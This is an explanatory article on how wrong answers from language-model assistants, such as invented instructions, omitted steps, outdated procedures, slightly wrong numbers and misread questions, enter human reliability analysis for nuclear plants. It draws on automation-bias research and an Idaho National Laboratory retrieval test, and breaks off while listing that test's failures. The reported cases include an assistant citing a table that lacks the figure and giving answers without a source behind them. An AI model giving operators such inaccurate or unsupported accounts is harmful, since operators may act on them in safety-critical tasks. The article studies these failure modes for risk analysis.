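# Kinds of wrong advice from language models in human reliability analysis

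## Human failure events and where an assistant's answer enters them

Human reliability analysis is a branch of risk analysis that estimates how often people fail at tasks on which the safety of a plant, an aircraft or another technical system depends. It developed mainly in nuclear power and later spread to oil and gas. To make an estimate, the analyst needs to know what the operator has to do and what information is available to the operator. For decades that information came from instruments, alarms, written procedures and colleagues. Operators may now also get it from large language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to a question. These models can mislead in more ways than an alarm can. A false or missed alarm is wrong about whether something has happened, while a model's answer may contain an invented instruction, omit a necessary step, repeat a superseded procedure,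 give a slightly wrong number, or be correct for a question the operator did not mean to ask.

The nuclear industry has come to the subject late. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, recalls that three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together, whereas regulators now discuss uses for it. Bye, who works at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's Halden project in Norway, leaves open whether analysts can apply their existing methods to the human part alone or must treat operator and tool as one system. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory and noted that researchers had not yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear operation relate to trust in language models. Current claims about how operators catch a wrong answer therefore rest largely on evidence from other settings, much of it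 about everyday mistakes.

### The plant risk model and its human failure events

A nuclear plant's risk model, called a probabilistic risk assessment, maps how an upset can grow into an accident. It begins with an initiating event, such as a leak or the loss of a pump, that disturbs normal operation and requires a response. The model then branches according to whether each response succeeds or fails, and some branches end in core damage, meaning damage to the reactor fuel serious enough that radioactive material could escape. A failure that the analyst does not break down any further is a basic event. The model's main product is a list of the smallest combinations of basic events that lead to the bad outcome. The 2013 glossary of risk terms from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a plant that loses outside electricity and whose emergency diesel generators all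 fail. Those two failures are enough, whether or not the electric cooling pumps are also broken, because the pumps have no power.

A human failure event is a basic event in which the plant loses a needed function because people did the wrong thing or did nothing. It sits in the model beside the broken pumps and generators. The NRC counts a human error as a human failure event only if nobody corrects it and it leads to the loss of a component, system or function, so an operator who turns the wrong switch and turns it back in time does not appear in the model at all. Analysts define the event by the lost function and, where they can, by a deadline. One example in the NRC's 2005 guide to good practices is a crew that fails to start "feed-and-bleed" within 5 minutes after reactor pressure reaches 2,400 pounds per square inch. (Feed-and-bleed is an emergency way of cooling the reactor: operators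 pump water in and let it out through a relief valve.)

That definition does not include the reason for the failure. A crew could misread a gauge, argue for too long or follow bad advice from an assistant, and the human failure event would be the same. A wrong answer from the assistant is one way the event can happen, and the analyst has to work out how likely that is and how many chances the crew has to recover before the failure occurs.

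Analysts classify human failure events by what the operator did. In an error of omission, the operator fails to take a needed action, such as starting a safety system that the procedure requires. In an error of commission, the operator takes a wrong action, which may mean doing a required task incorrectly or doing something extra and harmful, such as shutting down emergency water injection while the reactor still needs it. Both terms describe the operator's conduct, not the text of an assistant's answer. An answer that omits a step can lead to an error of commission if the operator causes harm by carrying out the remaining steps.

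Risk models capture errors of omission better than errors of commission, and Boring and Joe (2014) explain why in *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis*. Nuclear analysts usually work from the top down. They start with equipment whose failure matters, ask whether people could cause that failure, and then search the operating procedures for steps that someone could get wrong. This method readily finds skipped steps but finds far fewer of the extra actions an operator might take, because the procedures don't list them. Analysts in the petroleum industry more often work from the bottom up, starting with the operator's task and asking where it could go wrong. Boring and Joe argue that this gives errors of commission a better chance of entering the model. An assistant's wrong answer can lead to such an error by suggesting an action that no procedure contains, and an analyst who reads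 only the procedures will not think of it.

### An invented leak

A single case will serve to make the terms concrete. The plant, its valve numbers and its pressures are all invented.

A pipe carries coolant from the reactor's main circuit, which normally runs at 155 bar, to a low-pressure purification system outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. The low-pressure end of the pipe begins to leak. Under the current procedure, the crew may search for the leak as long as the main circuit stays above 140 bar. When the pressure falls to 140 bar, the crew must stop the purification pump and then close valve V-214, which cuts off the pipe. Closing the valve with the pump still running would wreck the pump. A neighbouring pipe, which is intact, has a valve of the same type, V-241.

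With alarms sounding, an operator types a question to the assistant: which valve isolates the line, and at what pressure do I act?

The human failure event here is that the crew does not isolate the leaking pipe within ten minutes after pressure in the main circuit falls to 140 bar. Real risk models include accidents like this, in which high-pressure coolant enters a low-pressure system. The NRC is concerned about this coolant escaping outside the containment because radioactive material can reach the surroundings and the plant loses water that it would otherwise collect and pump back to cool the core.

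### How analysts estimate the chance of failure

The human error probability is the estimated chance that a given human failure event occurs when the task arises. For the leak, it is the chance that the crew misses the ten-minute deadline once the pipe has started leaking and the pressure has fallen to 140 bar. The model includes the frequency of pipe leaks as a separate number. The NRC's *General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*, from 2021, splits the estimate into the chances of two problems, either of which makes the action fail. The first is that the crew runs out of time, given that both the time available and the time needed vary from one occasion to the next. The second is that the crew has enough time but fails because a mental step goes wrong.

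The NRC's 2005 guide puts the usual probability of errors in routine testing and maintenance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, after allowing for checks that catch some of them. That range is for calm, familiar jobs and should not be applied to an operator who is consulting a language model about a leak. Older numerical guidance does not fill the gap. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* gave analysts a method called THERP for identifying and quantifying errors in plant tasks, and it included failure rates for simple manual actions. Boring and Joe found no widely accepted approach for errors of commission that involve more thought than a slip of the hand. Seven years later, the NRC still listed the treatment of errors of commission as an area needing research. An operator who carefully closes the wrong valve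 on bad advice makes this kind of error, which existing methods cover poorly.

Analysts adjust the estimate with performance influencing factors, which are features of the situation that make error more or less likely. The NRC's 2021 method has 20 of them in four groups, covering the surroundings, the technical system, the personnel and the task. Time pressure and stress, familiarity with the scenario, training and interface design all apply to the operator at the keyboard. The factor closest to a wrong answer is "information availability and reliability". None of the 20 specifically covers advice that a machine writes on request, so an analyst has to express its effect through factors the NRC designed with other sources of information in mind.

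### How an assistant produces an answer

Many assistants like the one the operator is using combine a language model with a document search, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. Beforehand, software cuts the plant's procedures, manuals and reports into short passages and indexes them. When the operator types a question, a search program ranks the passages by how closely they resemble the question's wording or general meaning and picks out a few. The software then gives the question and the chosen passages to the language model, which produces the answer a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of all the text before it. The operator sees a few fluent sentences, perhaps with a link to the passages.

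Each step can go wrong separately. The operator's question mentions "the line" without naming it, so the assistant can't tell which pipe is leaking unless its designers have connected it to live plant data. The search selects passages that resemble the question, and a passage about V-241, or one from a withdrawn edition of the procedure, may resemble it as closely as the correct passage does. The model then writes its answer from the passages but doesn't have to copy them, so it may leave out a step of the procedure, change a figure or add something that no passage contained.

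In the basic design for retrieval, a language model receives passages before it writes its answer, and nothing compares the two afterwards unless the designers add that step. Yamani and colleagues therefore overstate what the basic design does when they describe retrieval as a way of crosschecking the answer against outside documents. They also mention that too much retrieved material can hide the important message from the operator.

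Bye notes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. The 94% figure is illustrative. Bye also distinguishes tools inside the control loop, which influence the state of the plant in real time through the operator, from tools outside it, such as a program engineers use to search old event reports. The same software can move from one category to the other. If a plant introduces a document search for its engineers and control-room staff begin to consult it during a leak, it has become an advisory system in the control loop, and Bye argues that the plant should then treat it as one.

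### Where the answer enters the operator's work

The NRC's 2021 method divides what one person or crew does in a task into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. It also covers coordination between separate teams, which the leak does not involve. In the leak, the operator detects the alarms and the falling pressure, understands that coolant is escaping through the purification pipe, decides to isolate it at 140 bar, and acts by stopping the pump and closing V-214. A cognitive failure mode is a way one of these steps fails, such as a wrong diagnosis or a wrong choice of action.

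An assistant could affect any of these stages. Bye lists possible uses that include filtering floods of alarms, suggesting what has gone wrong in the plant, and running partly automated procedures. A wrong alarm summary would harm detection, and a wrong explanation of the falling pressure would harm understanding. The question about the valve and the pressure comes at the decision stage, after the operator has correctly worked out that there is a leak.

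The pressure figure also affects detection. If the answer gives 125 bar instead of 140, the operator watches the gauge for 125. The gauge is accurate and the operator reads it correctly, but the needle passes 140 without anyone reacting. A wrong valve number affects the action instead, and the operator may perform it flawlessly on the wrong pipe. In neither case would a record of the operator's movements show clumsiness or inattention.

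This harm occurs only if the operator adopts the answer, which means taking its wrong content as the basis for acting or no longer looking for what it left out. An operator who reads "V-241", doubts it and checks the procedure has not adopted the answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it leads to errors of omission and commission when aids are imperfect; it affects experts and novices, individuals and teams, and training or instructions do not prevent it.

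### Five occasions for recovery

Recovery here means noticing and correcting an error before it causes the loss of function. (In the NRC's guide, a "recovery action" restores a function by working around failed equipment, whatever the cause of the failure.) An operator given a wrong answer has five chances to recover, or recovery points: reading the answer, checking the source, attempting the action, seeing the plant respond, and getting a review from another person.

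The later three have a basis in research on how people discover their own errors. Sellen collected nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes in a diary study and, in *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994), sorted them by how people had noticed them: from the action itself, from its outcome, from an obstacle that stopped the person going further, or because someone else pointed them out. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, review this work together with that of the psychologist James Reason, who named three means of detection: monitoring one's own actions, a signal from the environment, and another person.

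Which of these is available depends on the error. A slip is a failure to carry out one's intention, such as making tea when one meant to make coffee, and people often notice it in the act. A mistake is a faulty plan carried out as intended, so self-monitoring finds no conflict. Blavier and colleagues conclude that people can detect a mistake only from its outcome or through some outside obstacle or person. An operator who closes V-241 because of a wrong answer makes a mistake in this sense, since the action matches the intention. But an operator with an assistant has the faulty plan written on a screen beforehand, which the people in Sellen's diaries often lacked, and this provides the two early recovery points.

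An operator can catch a wrong answer with the least effort while reading it, but has to know something that conflicts with the text, such as that V-241 belongs to the other pipe or that nobody closes that valve with the pump running. In a 1982 experiment by Allwood and Montgomery, summarised by Blavier and colleagues, people solving statistical problems caught their errors by comparing a result with what they expected, by reacting to something strange in it, by a vague, unexplained unease, or by a routine check made without any suspicion. All but the routine check depend on the answer looking odd, and a wrong answer in good technical prose may not look odd.

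To check the source, the operator must have the current edition of the procedure within reach and find the right page while the pressure falls. Checking routinely helps because the operator then checks even when the answer does not look suspicious. Which errors the check can catch depends on what the operator opens. A link to the retrieved passage will reveal a figure that the model altered, but not that the passage came from the wrong procedure, because the answer agrees with the passage.

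Attempting the action helps only if something blocks it. Blavier and colleagues give the example of a person who cannot open a door because they have the wrong key. In a plant, the obstacle might be a valve that is already closed, a label that names another system, or an interlock, a device that prevents an operation under certain conditions. Designers put interlocks where they foresaw a danger, so a wrong action that nobody foresaw may meet no obstacle. If the wrong content leads the operator to wait, as the figure of 125 bar does, there is no action to block.

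Sellen found that people catch an error from its outcome only under certain conditions, which Blavier and colleagues list: the person must expect a particular result, be able to perceive the actual one, be watching closely enough, and connect the surprise with what they did. After closing V-241, the operator expects the pressure to steady. It keeps falling, which is visible and surprising, but a second leak or a valve that had not closed fully would look much the same. Sellen and Norman treat detecting an error, identifying it and recovering from it as separate processes, and an operator can notice that something is wrong without working out what. Time matters as much as visibility, because any time spent working out the problem comes out of the ten minutes available.

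Review by another person requires a colleague who is present, competent and willing to speak. In practice a supervisor may step in before anyone touches a valve. This can help because people fixate on their own account of events. Woods found in 1984 that operators easily caught their own errors of execution, but that errors of diagnosis needed an outsider with a fresh mind. However, Doireau and colleagues reported in 1997 that outsiders detected only about 30% of errors. Outsiders did better when they were experts, when the error was a mistake rather than a slip, and when they were present as it happened. A shift supervisor looking at a wrong valve number would often meet all those conditions, but none of these studies involved a machine's answer that the supervisor might also be inclined to believe.

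### Dependence between the checks

Long before language models, reliability analysts learned to distrust the assumption that a series of checks, like the five recovery points here, will fail independently and so let very few errors through. The NRC's 2005 guide does allow an analyst to lower the estimated probability of an error where a later check can catch it, such as an independent verification with a written checklist or an alarm that nobody could overlook. It suggests that each check might reduce the probability by a factor of ten, provided the checks are independent. Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely. For maintenance and testing errors, the guide gives rough values for the chance of a second failure once the first has happened. The chance is 1% to 10% where dependence is low, 10% to 50% where it is high, above 50% where it is very high, and 100%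 where it is complete.

The guide also does not allow credit for two checks that rely on the same job aids and cues. When an operator uses an assistant, a supervisor who confirms the valve number by reading it off the operator's screen has the same cue as the operator and adds little. A supervisor who opens the procedure or knows the pipes adds much more. Reading the answer and checking its source are also dependent. An operator who saw nothing odd in the text has less reason to open the document, so the errors that pass the first check are the least likely to receive the second.

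In its newer treatment, the NRC asks how the failure of one action changes the context of the next. By the time the crew can tell from the falling pressure that closing V-241 did not stop the leak, it has taken a sound pipe out of service and has several fewer minutes to find V-214.

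## What false alarms and missed alarms leave the operator

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent decades measuring what operators do when an alarm misleads them. An analyst who needs a number for the effect of a wrong written answer may want to borrow one from those experiments. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the experiments measured and how closely a written answer resembles an alarm.

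### Two kinds of alarm error

An alarm monitors one condition, such as a leak, that is either present or absent, and the alarm either sounds or stays silent. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well a detector tells real events from noise, arranges the four combinations in a two-by-two table. An alarm for a real event is a hit, an event without an alarm is a miss, an alarm without an event is a false alarm, and silence when there is no event is a correct rejection.

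Suppose a leak detector faces 10,000 occasions and a leak is present on 1% of them. The detector sounds for 95% of the real leaks, but also on 5% of the occasions without a leak. The counts are then:

| | Leak present | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 (hits) | 495 (false alarms) |
| Alarm silent | 5 (misses) | 9,405 (correct rejections) |

Suppose an event occurs on 100 of 10,000 occasions, and a system detects 95% of events and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other occasions. It raises 590 alarms, of which 95, about 16%, are true. On the 9,410 occasions without an alarm, there is no event on 9,405, or 99.95%. In general, if p is the share of occasions with an event, h the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f), and the share of occasions without an alarm that have no event is (1 − p)(1 − f) / ((1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1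 − h)).

Both shares change with how common the event is. If a leak were present on half of the occasions, the same detector would be right 95% of the time when it sounded an alarm and 95% of the time when it stayed silent. Several of the alarm experiments below include a real event in about half of their trials, a much higher rate than in a plant.

An operator who works with the 1% detector will learn to respond slowly to alarms, because most are false, and to watch the gauges less, because there is almost never a leak when the alarm is silent. Both habits are sensible and do harm only on the 100 occasions with a leak, when the operator may respond slowly to the 95 that set off the alarm and fail to notice the other 5.

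Designers can trade false alarms against misses by moving the threshold, the amount of evidence the detector needs before it sounds. Wickens and Colcombe observed in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) that designers usually set the threshold low because they expect a miss to be worse than a false alarm. When the hazard is also rare, false alarms become common. In some air traffic control systems that predict conflicts between aircraft, more than half of the alarms may be false.

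### Compliance, reliance and the chance to recover

Joachim Meyer, a researcher on warning systems, separated two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting as the alarm indicates when it sounds. Reliance means not acting, and not taking precautions, while it is silent. Frequent false alarms should weaken compliance (the "cry wolf" effect), and frequent misses should weaken reliance, so that operators go back to watching the instruments themselves. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that too much compliance leads to errors of commission and too much reliance to errors of omission.

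False alarms and missed alarms leave the operator different chances to recover. In the invented plant, suppose an alarm indicates a leak in the purification pipe when there is none. The alarm names a specific place, which prompts the operator to check the pressure gauge, and the gauge still shows 155 bar. If the operator isolates the pipe anyway, the plant loses its purification system for a while, but the gauge continues to show that nothing was wrong.

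If the pipe is leaking and the alarm stays silent, the operator has no message to doubt, no source to look up and no action to attempt, so three of the five recovery points never arise. The operator or a colleague can still notice the falling pressure, but only if one of them looks at a gauge without a prompt. In the meantime, the pressure falls towards 140 bar.

People who expect an alert to miss failures can do very well at catching them. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. Each trial lasted 30 seconds. One group had no aid, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught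 all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures. The researchers told participants what kind of error to expect, and after every trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had responded correctly.

Students with the miss-prone alert accepted its silence in only 5% of the failures it missed, while those with the false-alarm-prone alert agreed with 35% of its false alarms. The students who expected misses had been reading the gauge themselves, which took attention. When their alert sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as the group with the perfect alert. Students used to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse than students with no aid at telling failures from normal readings.

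### Whether the two responses are independent

If compliance and reliance were separate, an alert that never misses would deserve full trust whenever it was silent, however many false alarms it gave. Dixon and colleagues found otherwise. The group with false alarms tracked the target badly even before any alarm had sounded in a trial, with an average error of 243 against 131 for the group with the perfect alert. They seem to have been checking the gauge during silences that were always right. (The paper's text credits the perfect alert with better tracking than no aid, while its printed averages, 131 and 98, point the other way. Either figure is far below 243.)

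Dixon and colleagues suggested three reasons. The false alarms added many more sounds, which may have pulled attention away from the tracking task. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, so they may lower people's trust in the whole system. Or participants may have looked at the gauge in advance to be ready for the next alert.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested whether the effect holds in a system that makes both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each preceded by a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". Both cues were equally visible, and participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. Changing the share of correct green cues from 75% to 95% did not affect how people responded to red ones. The accuracy of red cues did affect responses to green ones,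 and when only 75% of red cues were correct, participants gave green cues no weight, even though 90% of them were correct. This counts against the simple version of the explanation that false alarms matter more because they are more noticeable. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than they fear a false alarm, so that any loss of trust makes them stop relying on the system when it reports no threat.

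In two other experiments, Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a traffic display that warned of possible collisions while they did a tracking task. The display made 10 false alerts and 10 misses in one experiment, and 16 false alerts and 4 misses in the next. With more false alerts, the pilots complied less but tracked better, probably because misses were rarer and they could leave the display alone while it was quiet. In Dixon's experiment, the false-alarm group's alert had no misses to reduce, so the false alarms only did harm.

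In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, a 2014 paper from a US naval laboratory, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that people hardly adjusted their behavior to an alarm's threshold. Sixty students operated a simulated mine drill and had to switch to a hidden window to see whether a cart was ready. A tone alerted them to ready carts. The four versions of the alert system distinguished ready carts from others equally well but had different thresholds for sounding the tone. The students answered about 97% of the tones in every version, and they did not check the window more often without a tone when the system missed more carts. But nobody told them about the misses, and switching windows took very little time or effort.

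The dispute matters to an analyst because it determines whether the two human error probabilities can be estimated separately. If a control room's false alarms also change how operators behave when the alarm is silent, the chance that they overlook an unannounced leak depends on the alarm's false alarms as well as its misses. The experiments support some link of this kind, mostly an effect of false alarms on behavior during silence. However, the direction of the link varies with whether misses fall at the same time, and the link may disappear when people never find out about the errors.

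### From alarms to advice

An alarm draws attention to a problem, and the operator decides what to do about it. A decision aid also offers a diagnosis or an action. Wickens, Clegg, Vieane and Sebok (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared wrong advice with missing advice in a simulated process-control task. Participants with the aid first completed several trials in which it was always right, so that they came to depend on it. Then, without warning, the advice disappeared for one group and was wrong for another. A control group worked without the aid.

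Correct advice had made diagnosis faster, more accurate and less tiring. When the advice failed, all three got worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who lost the advice took longer and became somewhat less accurate, as one would expect of operators out of practice at looking for themselves.

The alarm research also found false alarms worse than misses, but for a nearly opposite reason. False alarms did damage in Dixon's experiment because participants stopped believing them and wasted time on checks, whereas participants in the 2015 experiment were harmed by believing wrong advice. An analyst who carried over the rule "false alarms are worse" would rank the errors correctly but misunderstand the cause, and so look for the wrong remedies. An operator who has stopped believing alarms needs a more selective alarm, while one who believes bad advice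 needs a reason to doubt it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues recommend that aids show lower confidence when the situation is uncertain.

An often-repeated figure on wrong instructions comes from a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of pilots using the automated checklist shut down that engine, against 25% of those using a traditional one. The original study, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), compared two electronic checklists with a paper one, and crews working from memory with crews working from a list. It concluded that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to take the state of the aircraft from the list instead of from the aircraft's own systems. Asking crews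 to perform the steps from memory had a similar effect.

The percentages probably rest on very few people. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes a simulator trial of the same three checklists, two electronic and one paper, with 12 aircrews from one airline. If the engine shutdown took place on those flights, about four crews used each checklist, and 75% against 25% means three crews against one. The result is in the same direction as those of larger studies, but 75% is too uncertain to use in a risk model.

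The psychologist Linda Skitka worked with NASA on automated monitoring aids. In the first experiment in *Automation*, she had 80 students perform a simplified flying task with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering a red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

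The aided students overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students overlooked 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directions, and 23% of them followed all six. They did this even though they thought the aid was only about 81% reliable, when it was 94% reliable. Over all 100 events, they still gave more correct responses than the unaided students, about 89 against 84.

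Skitka's students followed about 65% of the wrong directions and missed about 41% of the unannounced events, against 35% and 5% in Dixon's experiment. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the frequency of errors and the feedback on them may explain the gap. Dixon's unreliable alerts were wrong in 32 of 80 trials, and participants found out about each error within seconds. Skitka's aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, and the students received feedback only on practice runs. People seem more likely to miss errors that are rare and not pointed out to them, and a plant would presumably not install an assistant that was wrong as often as Dixon's alerts.

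Skitka's second experiment tested remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. In each pair, the second person watched the same display while doing arithmetic. Pairs made as many errors of omission and commission as single students. Telling participants that they must verify every direction did not help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" next to it. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but left errors of omission unchanged. The pairs' results are discouraging evidence for review by another person as a recovery point, although a shift supervisor knows far more than a student co-pilot and may have a separate source to consult.

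Professionals make these errors too. For *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots in airline-type cockpits with electronic displays fly simulated scenarios that gave opportunities for both errors. Instructions meant to make the pilots feel accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt personally accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there, so an operator who recalls after an event that the gauge agreed with the advice may be mistaken.

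People in these experiments follow bad advice in two ways, and the error counts do not separate them. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people follow a machine without consulting easily available evidence, and strong automation bias when they follow it despite knowing of contrary evidence. The difference matters for recovery because putting the current procedure one click away may help an operator who would not otherwise have looked, but it does nothing for one who has read "V-214" in the procedure and still closes V-241 because the assistant's answer seemed better informed.

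Errors of omission have an even wider range of causes. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) for the clinicians reading them to check again before deciding whether to recall a woman for more tests. The software helped some readers with some cases and made other readers worse, even readers who said they mistrusted it. False marks take time to dismiss, so a reader under pressure may not finish the search. Genuine marks are less persuasive among many obviously false ones. A reader who would have recalled a woman because of a moderately suspicious area may instead wait for the software to mark it, and decide against recall if it doesn't. And since most unmarked areas are harmless, it is reasonable to search them less carefully, but a reader who does so may miss an unmarked cancer.

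Most of these causes have little to do with blind trust, and a remedy for one may not address another. For example, a hospital might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the marks. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this could fail if the main problem was that readers had raised their threshold for recalling a patient, and that it could add to the time pressure.

### Is every wrong answer a false alarm or a miss?

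The argument for treating wrong answers as alarm errors is that every wrong answer contains something false, which corresponds to a false alarm, or lacks something true, which corresponds to a miss. If that is right, analysts need no new classification and can use the existing alarm experiments and the theory behind them.

The two-by-two table, however, requires a fixed state for the machine to report, a yes-or-no output, and feedback from which users learn how often the machine is wrong. Written advice fully meets none of these conditions. Alberdi and colleagues themselves limited their analysis of alerting tools to prompts, leaving out tools that suggest specific actions.

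A leak detector reports on a state that its designers chose in advance. When an operator asks an assistant which valve isolates "the line", the right answer depends on the question, which may be ambiguous. "V-241 isolates the line" is true of the intact pipe and false of the leaking one. To place that answer in the table, an analyst has to know which pipe the operator meant, and no instrument records that. In hindsight, the analyst can solve this by defining the state as whatever the operator needed to know, but that does not help the operator at the time. Someone who doubts an alarm can check the plant, but here the plant may seem to confirm the answer, since V-241 exists and does isolate a line.

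The yes-or-no condition fails more plainly. Suppose the assistant says to close V-214 at 125 bar, when the correct procedure is to stop the pump first and then close V-214 at 140 bar. The pressure counts as both a false alarm and a miss, because the answer gives a wrong value and omits the right one, whereas each occasion in the alarm table falls into exactly one cell. The missing pump step also differs from a silent alarm, because the operator sees an answer that looks complete instead of seeing nothing. In the 2015 experiment the advice was missing from the task altogether, so the milder effect found there does not necessarily apply to a step missing from an answer.

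An analyst who splits an answer into separate claims can calculate the share of claims that are true, which corresponds to the share of alarms that are true, and the share of needed items that appear, which corresponds to the detection rate. The false alarm rate has no counterpart, because it divides false alarms by all the occasions on which there was nothing to report, and nobody can count everything an answer rightly left out unless the analyst first draws up a closed list of items to check, such as the steps of one procedure. Without that count, the analyst cannot calculate the share of silences that are true or a sensitivity score like the one Dixon and colleagues computed.

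Most of the alarm results depend on feedback. Dixon's and Wiczorek's participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, while Zuniga's were not told about the misses and did not adjust to them. An operator may find out quickly that an assistant's answer about routine maintenance was wrong, but answers about leaks are rarely tested. There may also be no single error rate to learn. If, for illustration, an assistant answers 99% of routine questions and 70% of questions about leaks correctly, and one question in a hundred is about a leak, the operator will see a tool that is right 98.7% of the time, with no hint that 30% of its answers about leaks are wrong. The 2015 experiment comes closest to this situation, because its participants had seen only correct advice before the first failure.

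Some of the alarm research applies to language models. If an assistant reads live plant data and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the purification pipe is leaking, its answer works as an alarm, and the calculation with rare events applies in full. For other answers, Skitka's and Wickens's experiments give good reason to expect that some operators will adopt false content even with accurate instruments in view, and that people with an aid will search less for what it leaves out. None of the rates measured in students can serve as a human error probability for a control room.

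The link that Alberdi and colleagues drew between the machine's error and the operator's does not hold for written answers. In the leak, the link is reversed, because the false figure of 125 bar leads to an error of omission and the missing pump instruction leads to an error of commission.

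## How to sort wrong answers into five kinds

A written answer, unlike an alarm, can fail several standards, so an analyst should first ask which ones it fails. Five standards matter to an operator, and failing each one is a separate kind of wrong answer.

| Kind | What the answer is wrong against | Definition | Example from the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The plant and its documents | Content that corresponds to nothing in the plant or its documents | An instruction to open valve V-219, which the plant does not have |
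| Omitted content | Completeness | A step, condition, warning or possible cause that the answer needed and left out | "Close V-214 at 140 bar", with no instruction to stop the pump first |
| Outdated or misapplied procedure | The procedure in force here and now | A real instruction that a newer one has replaced, or that belongs to other equipment or another situation | A limit of 125 bar copied from a withdrawn edition |
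| Slightly wrong number | The true value | A false value close enough to the true one to look right | A limit of 125 bar that no edition has ever given |
| Misread question | The question the operator meant | A correct answer to a different question | V-241 and its pressure limit, which are right for the intact pipe |

The "outdated or misapplied procedure" kind also includes values and descriptions taken from a real document that does not apply. If a task has a written procedure, the analyst can judge whether an answer is complete by checking it against the procedure's steps, conditions and warnings. If a question has no written procedure, such as what might be making the pressure fall, a competent person has to list what the answer needed, and two competent people may draw up different lists.

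### A decision rule

To apply the definitions, the analyst needs the question and answer, the operator's account of what they wanted to know, and the plant's documents, including withdrawn editions and those for similar equipment. The analyst does not need to know how the software works. After separating the answer into items (each instruction, value, condition or named piece of equipment), the analyst takes these steps in order:

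1. Ask whether the whole answer would be correct, complete and current for some other question. If so, label it a misread question and stop.
2. For each false item, look for a real document that gives it for an earlier date, other equipment or another situation. If there is one, label the item an outdated or misapplied procedure.
3. If there is none, ask whether the item is a false value that a competent operator would let pass. If so, label it a slightly wrong number.
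4. Label every remaining false item a fabrication.
5. Compare the answer with the list of what the operator needed, and label each gap omitted content. If the gap exists only because the answer follows a document that does not apply, label it an outdated or misapplied procedure instead.

Suppose the assistant tells the operator to close V-214 at 125 bar. That is not the correct, current answer to any other question, so the analyst searches the withdrawn editions in step 2. The figure is outdated if one of them gives 125 bar, and a slightly wrong number otherwise. The answer also leaves out the pump, so it gets a second label, omitted content, unless the withdrawn edition lacked that step too. If the assistant had said 14 bar, the analyst would identify the error in step 4, because most operators would find that limit too far off to accept.

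The answer V-241 is harder to classify because the operator asked only about "the line". If the assistant gives V-241 with the intact pipe's own pressure limit, it has correctly answered one possible reading of the question, so the label is misread question. But if the operator had typed "the leaking purification line" and the assistant had still replied that V-241 isolates it, the answer would be wrong for that pipe. The label would then be misapplied procedure, because the instruction is real but belongs to other equipment.

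### Idaho National Laboratory's five failures

Idaho National Laboratory has published examples of wrong answers to questions about nuclear documents, although they come from licensing work, not a control room. A plant that wants to produce more power must apply to the NRC for a power uprate, and the application draws on thousands of pages. In *AI for Interpreting Nuclear Power Plant Documents for Power Uprates*, Mapes, Giraud and colleagues (2025) tested whether a retrieval assistant could find the facts for such an application. They gave it 20 documents, totaling 6,662 pages, for the Joseph M. Farley plant. These included the plant's safety analysis report and a generic document that explains the standard operating limits for a family of similar plants. They told the model to give precise answers, to reply "I don't know" when unsure, and not to invent information.

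After one question that the assistant answered correctly, the researchers took a single sentence from Farley's real application. According to that sentence, the containment spray system keeps the pressure in the containment below its design value of 54 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure) during a loss of coolant or a main steam line break. They then asked questions that should have recovered the facts in it, and described five failures:

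- Asked for the design pressure, the assistant answered 55 psig. The search had found the generic document and missed the plant's safety report, which gives 54 and takes precedence.
- Given the words "Peak design pressure containment", it answered 54 psig, which is correct, but cited a table that does not contain the figure.
- Asked whether the spray system limits the pressure, it answered correctly from what the model had learned in training. The retrieved text was irrelevant, so the answer had no source behind it.
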